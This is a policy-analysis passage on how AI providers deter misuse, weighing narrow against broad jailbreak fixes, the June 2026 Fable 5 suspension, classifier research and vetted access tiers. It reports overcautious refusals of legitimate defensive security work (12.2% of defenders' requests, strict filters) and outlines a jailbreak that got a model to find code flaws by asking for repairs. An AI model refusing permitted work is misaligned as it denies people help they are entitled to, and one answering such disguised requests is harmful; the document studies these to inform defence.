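A provider could study overload with the method used in the Austrian snowfall study, by finding something that slows its reviewers without affecting misusers, such as a fault in the reviewers' software. If misuse rises in the weeks after a fault, and rises more after longer faults, reduced enforcement is a likely cause. Staff holidays would be a poor choice because misusers may also have more free time then. Denial-of-service attacks, for example, increase during school holidays.

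### When the provider responds quickly

A publicised failure could also strengthen deterrence if people hear that the provider blocked the jailbreak within a day and banned everyone who had used it. The stranger's estimated chance of success has risen from 0.1 to 0.18, which adds 8 to the value of an attempt. If the bans raise his estimated chance of a penalty from 0.1 to 0.3, they subtract 10. The attempt now seems worth −7 to him, so he is less willing to try than he was before anyone found the jailbreak.

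This works only if he hears both pieces of news. Suppose 1,000 people like him read the boast, and 600 of them also hear about the bans. Those 600 still stay away, but the other 400 now try. To reduce the total number of people trying, the provider would have to discourage more than 400 who were already misusing the model. Hearing both pieces of news lowers the value of an attempt by only 2, so it would stop only those who were close to giving up.

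Experience with booters suggests that such news doesn't reach everyone. Three-quarters of the network addresses that visited the seized websites visited only one of them, so many customers probably learned about the police action when their usual site stopped working. Some automated customers, probably resellers, kept sending orders to seized booters for months.

To reach other potential users, British police replied to people who asked for booters on a hacking forum, and Dutch police posted warnings in the Telegram channels that booters used. An AI provider could similarly announce a fix and the resulting bans on the forum where the boast appeared. It would have to be sure the fix worked, because readers could test it within minutes, and a false announcement would advertise the jailbreak again.

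Police also made customers doubt the sellers. They ran fake booters that collected the details of people who signed up. In Britain, the National Crime Agency set up these sites and refused to disclose how many it had. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, although interest faded after about a week. Real booters that reopened under new names got 80–90% less traffic than the old sites.

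Services that rent out jailbroken models might be vulnerable to the same kind of distrust. Customers can't easily tell whether such a service is genuine, a fraud or a police trap, and news that a provider has shut one down gives them reason to be wary of the next. Such distrust would do little to discourage people who can jailbreak a model themselves.

The effect of bans may also wear off. All the booters seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed. That wave was smaller than the December one, so it isn't clear whether customers had become used to seizures or only the most committed ones were left. Britain's National Crime Agency has since combined seizures with adverts again, launching a new Google campaign on the same day that police in several countries seized 27 more booters.

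## When a jailbreak is found, should the fix be narrow or broad?

A provider fixing a jailbreak has to decide how much to block. A narrow fix blocks the reported jailbreak and its close variants, while a broad fix blocks a whole category of requests, including some harmless ones. After one reported jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic first switched the model off for everybody, the broadest fix possible, and later replaced that with a much narrower fix.

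### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had found a way around its safeguards. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with security flaws. It refused to review the code for flaws but repaired the code when asked. It had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker might use the same approach to find flaws in someone else's code.

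Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models.

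At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order imposing export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Foreign nationals could no longer use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

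On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

One finding therefore changed access for every user of the model. The public accounts don't mention any misuser copying Amazon's technique before Anthropic blocked it, so the case is not evidence that misuse spread.

### What the government feared

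Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw a copy of his letter, and The Straits Times published both of their stories. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters reported that he wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. They may disagree only about whether citing a law on military intelligence counts as giving a reason.

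Accounts of the hours before the order also conflict. Someone familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blames the way Anthropic reacted to the concern. These anonymous sources each had a side to defend.

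Anthropic and the US government had also quarrelled earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't tell how much of the government's reaction was due to the jailbreak.

Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it wrote that the technique had found a small number of minor flaws that were already public, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. In the later tests mentioned in the first section, at least three less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could show how to exploit one of them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument.

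These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the Amazon researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. If the flaws were easy to find, a weak model would find them as well as a strong one. Only a test on hard, undiscovered flaws could show whether the technique also gave access to skills that weaker models lack. Anthropic says it gave no such access. In mid-June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the researchers' report, so few people could check that claim.

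The figure of over 99% for the new classifier also comes from Anthropic. News reports such as Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) repeat it but don't independently confirm it. We know of the government researchers' favourable opinion of the safeguards only from Anthropic's account.

### How the two kinds of fix work

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above 70. A misuser's request for ransomware would score 80, but he finds a disguise that lowers the score by 15 points. The request now scores 65, so the classifier lets it through.

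For a narrow fix, the provider uses examples of the disguise to train the classifier to recognise it, so that the request scores 80 again. Other requests keep roughly the same scores.

For a broad fix, the provider could lower the threshold to 50. The disguised request still scores 65, but the classifier now blocks it, along with requests that use other disguises that lower the score by up to 30 points, even if the provider has never seen them. But the classifier also blocks every honest request that scores between 50 and 70.

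That band is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got into the margin but not past it. In the example, this would be like lowering a harmless request's score from 60 to 45. The researchers got around the safeguard, but what they obtained was something the provider would have been willing to give them.

A wide margin therefore creates more opportunities for harmless jailbreaks, because each harmless task a model refuses is one that someone could trick it into doing. Any of these jailbreaks can make the news. If such news encourages misusers, as the previous section suggested it might, a wide margin could itself cause some of that encouragement. Officials may also have trouble telling minor jailbreaks from serious ones.

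Anthropic designed its new classifier narrowly, to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, but it still increased false alarms in ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted something like this in June, writing that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the prompts were ordinary defensive requests, and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defence. If Anthropic's figures are right, the technique can be blocked, contrary to her claim, but blocking it does have a drawback, as she predicted.

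The more a jailbreak resembles honest requests, the more a narrow fix will affect honest users. If the jailbreak relies on strings of odd symbols, the provider can block it and hardly any customer will notice. But if it is disguised as a request to repair code, a classifier trained to flag it will also flag some honest requests, because programmers ask for code repairs all day.

### How well a narrow fix covers variants

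A narrow fix would be of little use if a misuser could get around it by changing a few words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a defence can learn from very few examples. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak methods. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different kinds of harm. The best of the five defences they compared was a classifier trained on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

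In tests, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same six kinds and by 93.6% for unseen, altered versions. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks across both groups succeeded about 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% with all of them. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote rules for matching suspicious text, also worked well on the familiar kinds of attack but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones.

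These reductions affect someone who copies a jailbreak differently from someone who adapts it. Suppose the original worked half the time. After the fix, an exact copy works 0.2% of the time and an altered version 3.2%. If every attempt were independent, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 4% chance of succeeding at least once with the exact copy, but a 48% chance with altered versions. A narrow fix could therefore stop someone who copied the jailbreak from a forum but only delay the person who wrote it. The provider may also notice the writer's failed attempts and ban them before they succeed.

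Real misusers would probably succeed more often than the altered attacks in this study. The researchers chose the alterations in advance, whereas a misuser can see what the fix blocks and change his approach. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design new attacks around it. The protected models, such as GPT-4o, are also old now.

The study can't show much about the harm to people like Moussouris. Peng and colleagues kept the classifier's overall refusal rate on harmless prompts near its original level, but they took those prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations that had been filtered to remove inappropriate content. Few of the prompts would have looked like requests to analyse malware.

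Rapid fixes also depend on finding the jailbreak. The study assumes that a provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if it couldn't catch it in time. If a conversation looks innocent even afterwards, the provider has no example to train on. The need to detect jailbreaks after the fact is one reason Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, although it says the policy has hurt it with customers.

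Peng and colleagues accept that fixing a jailbreak quickly isn't always enough. A criminal who needs a model's help for weeks may lose it halfway through, when the provider blocks his method. But if a single answer can cause great harm, the fix comes too late to stop the first person who gets one.

### Blocking the whole category

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic's researchers train classifiers without needing an example of the jailbreak. Developers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model uses the rules to generate many example requests and answers, and the developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

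Checking the answers is useful because a misuser can disguise his question in countless ways but still needs an answer that he can use. However, he can also ask for a disguised answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Perez and Sharma (2026) describe this kind of weakness in classifiers that look at an answer in isolation. Their newer version reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. As the first section described, this design starts with a check that takes little computation. It needs only a fortieth of the computation of a system that runs the full conversation classifier every time.

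People then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. They could adjust their methods as they went, so this was a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. In ordinary use, the system refused 0.05% of requests.

This is good evidence against universal jailbreaks, but a misuser may not need one. An attack that got full answers to three of the eight questions would fail the test but might still give him everything he wanted. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Other companies' safeguards have held up less well against outsiders. AISI, for example, quickly succeeded against GPT-5.5.

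### What honest users lose

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all requests, and the rate for one group can be much higher. If one request in 1,000 came from somebody defending a computer network, and the system refused half of those and nothing else, the overall rate would be 0.05%.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports a study by the company Scale AI of 2,390 real exchanges between AI models and defenders in an American cybersecurity competition. In the competition, students protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. The models refused 12.2% of the defenders' requests, even though every request had a legitimate purpose.

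| What the student was doing | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |
| **All requests** | **12.2%** |

Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of a refusal. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload". Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often. When the researchers resubmitted refused requests that included such explanations, models refused 21.8% with the explanation left in and 13.7% with it removed. Campbell suspects that models treat a claim of permission as a sign that the task is dangerous.

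The study came out three months before Fable 5, so it doesn't measure the wide margin, and students in a competition may word things differently from professionals. But it suggests that a broad fix based on suspicious words would be bad, because a misuser with time to experiment can learn to avoid those words, and a defender whose network is failing will type whatever comes to mind, suspicious or not.

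Fable 5's filters were probably the strictest on any leading model when it was released, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, which gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of this strictness. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers.

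In practice, a blocked user usually gets an answer from a weaker model, so the loss is smaller than that. On another test, of long practical tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 completed 17.6% of those the safeguards passed to it. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

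Refusing a defender can also help misusers. If a model won't help a hospital technician fix a flaw, the flaw stays open to anyone who finds it, with or without AI. Moussouris made this argument again after Fable 5 came back, complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails". She runs a company that helps others manage vulnerabilities, so she sees defenders' problems every day and may see less of what misusers do. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws go unrepaired because a model refused to help.

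### A comparison with numbers

Suppose a jailbreak becomes public, and misusers would send 1,000 harmful requests with it over the next month. Of these, 800 copy the published method and 200 use altered versions. The provider can choose between two fixes:

- The narrow fix blocks 99% of the copies and 94% of the altered versions, or 980 harmful requests. It also blocks 500 honest ones.
- The broad fix blocks 99.5% of both, or 995 harmful requests. It also blocks 50,000 honest ones.

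The first two percentages are close to the results from Anthropic and from Peng and colleagues, and the other numbers are made up. The broad fix stops 15 more harmful requests and 49,500 more honest ones. If each blocked honest request costs its sender $2 worth of time, the extra cost is $99,000, or $6,600 for each extra harmful request it stops. The broad fix is worth having only if answering one harmful request does more than $6,600 of damage on average.

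The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Situation | Extra harmful requests that the broad fix blocks | Extra cost to honest users | Harm per request that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | $99,000 | $6,600 |
| Variants are easy to find | 250 | $99,000 | $396 |
| The narrow fix takes half the month to arrive | 505 | $99,500 | $197 |
| Each blocked honest request costs $20 | 15 | $990,000 | $66,000 |

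In the second row, half of the misusers use altered versions and the narrow fix stops only half of those. In the third, the provider can lower a threshold at once but needs 15 days to train a classifier on the jailbreak. In the fourth, the blocked requests matter more, perhaps because they come from people repairing hospital software.

Suppose the jailbreak helps people write convincing scam emails, and each answer does $500 of damage on average. The narrow fix is then better in the first and last rows, and the broad fix in the other two. If each answer instead has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $1 billion of damage, the average harm is $100,000 and the broad fix is better in every row. A provider can therefore reasonably use narrow fixes for scams and broad ones for biological weapons, even if the jailbreaks are equally easy to copy.

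Suspending the model would block all 1,000 harmful requests, five more than the broad fix. But if the model normally gets 10 million honest requests a month, suspending it would cost honest users $19.9 million more than the broad fix. Each of those five harmful requests would have to do about $4 million of damage to justify the suspension. A suspension makes more sense when the provider has no other fix, or has no idea how much the jailbreak unlocks.

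This calculation has to count only the extra harm, beyond what the misuser could do with other tools. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique got from Fable 5, the extra harm was close to zero. In that case, the new classifier prevented very little, and its main benefit may have been helping persuade the government to lift the controls. If the technique would also have worked on harder flaws that only a model as good as Fable 5 can find, the classifier's benefits could have clearly outweighed its drawbacks.

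This comparison leaves out what other misusers learn from the fix. A narrow fix stops the published jailbreak from working, but people who heard that it once worked may look for a variant. If many do, the situation in the first row gradually becomes the one in the second. A broad fix makes the search less rewarding, but it may also drive away honest users whose reports help a provider find jailbreaks early. No study has measured either effect.

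### Starting broad and narrowing later

A provider can use the broad fix while it builds the narrow one, then switch. Suppose the narrow fix takes three days to build. With no fix during that time, about 100 harmful requests would get through. The broad fix would block nearly all of them, but it would also block 5,000 honest requests worth $10,000 in total. That is a loss of about $100 per harmful request blocked, far less than the $6,600 lost for each additional one blocked by keeping the broad fix for the rest of the month.

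Anthropic did something similar with biology, but for longer and before anyone had reported a jailbreak. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let people use the model for everything else in the meantime.

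The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to a weaker model. Most of the requests no longer diverted should be from people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Professional researchers gained much less, because the classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

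The 85% figure doesn't show how many more harmful requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks them, but gives no figure. If the old version missed one harmful request in 1,000 and the new one misses two, the update was probably a good trade for questions about scams and possibly a bad one for questions about pathogens. Outsiders could judge such trades if providers published both figures after every change.

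A temporary broad fix can also become permanent if nobody has a strong reason to remove it. The people it inconveniences may switch to another provider, while the staff who narrow it take the blame if something goes wrong. Anthropic has so far narrowed its safeguards only partly. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it kept a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. It says the new safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to block a request than those on Opus 5.

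## Should safeguards be the same for every user?

A tester hired by a hospital to break into its network and report the weak points needs much the same help from a model as a criminal who wants to extort the hospital. A uniform safeguard treats every user the same, so a broad fix that blocks the criminal also blocks the tester. A targeted safeguard is stricter or looser depending on who the user is or how the account behaves. If the provider could tell the two apart, it could use a targeted safeguard to help the tester and refuse the criminal.

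### Judging the request and ignoring the person

Safeguards that are the same for every user don't require knowing who the user is, so a misuser gains nothing by using a false name or a borrowed account. There is also no privileged account to steal.

Providers can also design safeguards to ignore cover stories. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with words like "password" in their names, download them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical. In the student competition described earlier, students' explanations that they had permission made models refuse more often. A stated purpose can evidently make models either more or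 less likely to refuse, and a misuser can easily state a different one.

Linder and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring a request's stated purpose and rating its technical content on five parameters. The last column gives their experts' ratings for the cloud request.

| Parameter | What it measures | Cloud request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
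| Offensive Risk | How much harm could follow if the user is an attacker | Medium |
| Technical Complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve somebody's security | Limited |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users would ask for this | Low |

The provider then writes a rule based on the ratings. The strictest example rule in the paper allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. This rule would not allow the cloud request with either introduction.

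The parameters can also separate requests that older classifications treat alike. The paper compares two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk and quite common among honest users, and the Cisco request as medium risk, uncommon and much more technically demanding. But they rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible, so the strictest rule would refuse both. A provider that wants to allow the Windows request needs a rule that uses more of the parameters.

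So far, the framework relies on experts rating requests by hand, and they sometimes disagree. A provider would need software to rate requests. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that rating each request separately can miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts.

The framework can't help the hospital's tester if she and the extortionist ask for exactly the same thing, because all five ratings are then the same for both. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with access tiers, in which users who prove who they are can get more help.

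### What vetting adds

Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, or breaking into a system with its owner's permission, which security professionals do every day. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. It planned to block high-risk dual use requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

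We can work out when vetting is worthwhile. Suppose answering an honest request is worth V to the user, answering a harmful one does damage D, and a share m of the requests are harmful. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − m)V > mD, or m < V / (V + D)

If V is $50 and D is $5,000, the provider should answer only if fewer than about 1% of the requests are harmful.

Suppose a provider gets 10,000 requests a month for help with penetration testing. Answering an honest request gives the user $50 of help, and answering a harmful one causes $5,000 of damage. People who could pass a background check send 2,000 of the requests, of which two are harmful. Everyone else sends 8,000, of which 400 are harmful. About 4% of all the requests are harmful, so a provider that has to treat everyone alike should refuse them all. But only 0.1% of the first group's requests are harmful, so answering just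 that group would give honest users $99,900 of help and cause $10,000 of damage, a net gain of $89,900.

Vetting also makes close monitoring feasible, since a provider can watch a few thousand accounts closely but not millions. Professionals may accept this monitoring in return for better access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as such an exchange, in which security specialists accept more monitoring and get models without the usual filters.

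### Who can get fewer restrictions

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined its vetted access to Mythos 5 with an older scheme for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the new programme's three tiers. The table's last column gives Anthropic's results from testing Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each.

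| Access | Who can get it | What it covers | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigating incidents and analysing malware | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised break-ins and simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
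| Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, each reviewed with the US government | The fewest blocks | About 68% |

Without safeguards, the model succeeded 68% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

The results suggest that someone who lied to get into the Defense tier would get little help with a complete attack, while in the Red Team tier they would get almost all the help the model can give. Anthropic ran the test itself, with only ten challenges. The test also measures what the safeguards block, not how often vetted users misuse the model.

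OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. Since September 1, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that prevent a thief from logging in with only a stolen password.

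OpenAI measured how often its models answered requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it. To spare experts those refusals, OpenAI trained a separate model for Red members, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95.0%. Providers can therefore adjust safeguards for particular users more easily with classifiers, which they can switch off for one account, than with refusal training.

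In September 2026, OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. Users do not all have equal access to Astra's cyber capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained from Astra. Only selected Red customers can use it at first, and by default their requests must come from approved networks (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI is also giving more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through the Blue tier. In September, Google similarly offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

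The checks vary in how long they take. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. That was soon after the first version of the programme began, and Anthropic now expects checks to take a few days for the Defense tier and perhaps a few weeks for the Red Team tier. Fast approval helps honest users, but it leaves little time to investigate an applicant who has prepared a false history.

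### What the tiers have achieved

Vetted users have found many flaws. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Riley reports that an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them.

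Finding a software flaw protects people only if someone fixes it, so a case from Poland is more convincing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had observed.

Without a test of the public models on the same systems, we can't tell how many of these flaws the defenders found only because of their special access. The figures also measure only benefits. To judge the tiers fairly, outsiders would need to know how many vetted accounts were misused by their owners, how many were stolen, and how many harmful requests the models answered before anyone noticed. A provider could publish these counts every six months, as it already does for bans.

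The tiers also leave out some honest people. Individual researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, however good they are. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers find the Blue tier too limited, because attackers can use open models with their refusals removed. This complaint is easy to understand given the 2.0% figure, although many of the requests in that test would be risky to answer for a large group.

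Another question is who should decide. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help choose which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm that fails an AI company's check may lose business to one that passes. A power company in a country on bad terms with the United States might not pass a review in which the US government takes part, although its customers need electricity as much as anyone else does.

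### When trusted access leaks

In the example above, vetting was worth $89,900 a month because only two of the 2,000 requests were harmful. If misusers got hold of a trusted account, they could send another 18 harmful requests in an afternoon, which would do enough damage to cancel the whole benefit.

We can use the earlier formula to see why a trusted account is tempting to steal. Suppose its owner has a 0.9 chance of useful help with a crime worth 100 to him, at an effort of 2. But the provider knows his name, so his chance of a penalty is 0.3, and losing his career would cost him 500. The attempt is worth

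0.9 × 100 − 2 − 0.3 × 500 = −62

A thief who buys access to the account, and counts the price as a loss of 20, gets the same help. The provider doesn't know his name, so we can give him the original 0.1 chance of a penalty of 50:

0.9 × 100 − 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 65

On the public model, his attempt was worth 5. The penalty deters the owner but not the thief, who expects the provider to blame the owner.

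This is a spillover like the ones in the section on copying jailbreaks, except that access spreads instead of a technique, as with the keys that Storm-2139 used. The people who buy the access were never vetted.

An honest organisation can still have employees who misuse its account or lose the password. If a provider vets 500 organisations and gives 50 people at each access, 25,000 people have access. If each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the account or losing the password, the provider should expect two or three cases a year.

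Hardware keys and approved networks make leaks less likely, and records help the provider notice them. Anthropic's programme normally requires members to let the company keep data for this purpose. Organisations that already had permission to use certain models without data retention are exempt until Anthropic introduces a system for storing the data in the customer's own cloud. For now, a thief who got into one of those accounts would face fewer filters and leave fewer records.

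A provider can also limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. Even in the Red Team tier, Anthropic's real-time filters are supposed to block the deployment of ransomware. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a stricter arrangement, in which users reach Mythos 5 through a product that returns only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and refuses requests to steal data. A thief could still look for flaws in other people's code if the product lets him upload it, but he would have to write the attack himself.

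### When one group gets all the attention

Vetting depends on what users prove about themselves. A provider can also target its safeguards at accounts that look suspicious, but a conspicuous group of users can then draw the provider's attention away from other groups.

Suppose reviewers check the 100 most suspicious accounts each day. A notorious group opens 80 accounts, and all of them go to the top of the list. That leaves only 20 reviews for everyone else, so reviewers skip 80 accounts they would otherwise have checked. If strict filters also apply only to the top 100 accounts, the skipped accounts get more help from the model too.

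The provider can avoid the effect on filters by using a fixed standard. If every account that scores above 70 gets the strict filter, the notorious group's arrival doesn't change the filter for anyone else. But reviewers' time is limited, so the provider would have to reserve some of it for accounts outside the group. If it reserves 40 of the 100 reviews, the group can displace at most 60.

Baliga and colleagues advise that a defender who can commit in advance should threaten the actors who are closest to giving up and easiest to identify. Vetted users are easy to identify and have a lot to lose, so a published rule that misuse ends their access should work well on any who are tempted. Threats would do much less to deter an anonymous user with a throwaway account, so the provider has to rely on refusing his requests.

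The analogy is weak in three ways. The defender in the model has to choose whom to retaliate against, while a provider can refuse everybody at once. The defender also knows roughly how motivated each attacker is, which a provider can only guess. And the people threats affect least may be the most dangerous, so it would be a mistake to relax the filters on a terrorist group just because its members don't fear a ban.

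### Hidden trackers in cars

A provider could apply stricter safeguards to some accounts without revealing which ones. The best-known evidence that hidden protection can help people who don't have it comes from car theft.

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, with nothing on the outside to show that it's there. If the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, compared car theft in American cities before and after Lojack became available, and compared those cities with others where it wasn't yet on sale.

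When the share of cars with Lojack rose by one percentage point, car thefts fell by about 20% in large cities and about 5% in the rest of the state. Other kinds of crime hardly changed, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation, and thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary.

Suppose a city has 300,000 cars and 5,000 car thefts a year, and 1% of the cars, or 3,000, have trackers. Thieves would normally steal about 50 of those 3,000. If thefts fall by 20%, there are 1,000 fewer, or one for every three trackers. Since thieves can't tell which cars have trackers, about 990 of those 1,000 thefts would have been of cars without one.

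A steering-wheel lock works differently because a thief can see it. If all 3,000 owners had fitted visible locks, thieves could have avoided their cars and stolen 50 from other people instead, and the city would still have had 5,000 thefts.

Trackers in so few cars could matter this much because professionals steal many cars. If 1% of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals 100 cars a year has a 63% chance of taking at least one that does, and its signal may lead the police to a workshop full of other stolen cars. Some of the fall may therefore have come from arrests and closed workshops rather than from fear of trackers. The cities also weren't chosen at random, so the exact figures could be wrong even if the general conclusion is right.

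Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who bought Lojack received less than 10% of its total benefit to society. Too few people will buy a device that mostly protects strangers. An AI provider similarly has too little incentive to pay for investigations that mostly protect hospitals and other companies.

### Could a provider hide its monitoring?

Suppose a provider can investigate 5% of its accounts in detail each month. If it announces that it will investigate only accounts in its security programme, misusers will stay out of the programme. If it secretly picks accounts at random, a misuser with one account has a 5% chance of being investigated each month, while a misuser with 50 accounts has a 92% chance of having at least one investigated. If investigators can connect that account to the others, he could lose them all. Secret monitoring should therefore work best against resellers and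 other large operations, just as Lojack, a hidden tracking device for cars, should work best against professional thieves.

Random checks are poor at finding ordinary misusers. With the classifier from the earlier example, about 15% of flagged accounts belong to misusers, so investigating 500 flagged accounts would find about 77 misusers. If 1% of all users are misusers, investigating 500 random accounts would find about five. Random checks are useful mainly for catching people who have learned to avoid the classifier, so a provider might spend most of its time on flagged accounts and a little on a random sample.

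Secret monitoring, like the car trackers, deters people only if they know it exists. A provider would have to announce the programme and punish some of the people it catches, while keeping the list of monitored accounts secret.

The comparison with Lojack is closest for stolen API keys. A company could ask its provider to monitor its key for unusual use. A thief who buys a batch of stolen keys can't tell which ones are monitored, so he has to treat them all as risky. The provider could also leave decoy keys where thieves will find them, as the National Crime Agency did with its fake booters. Secret monitoring would cover only people using keys that don't belong to them and staff of companies that had asked for it.

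Monitoring ordinary accounts is harder to defend. A car owner puts a Lojack tracker in his own car, but a provider would be watching customers who hadn't specifically agreed to it. The monitoring deters misuse because no user can be sure of not being watched. That includes honest users, and some of them may stop asking about private matters, as with identity checks. Honest users would bear the burden of this protection and, unlike a Lojack owner's neighbours, would benefit little themselves.

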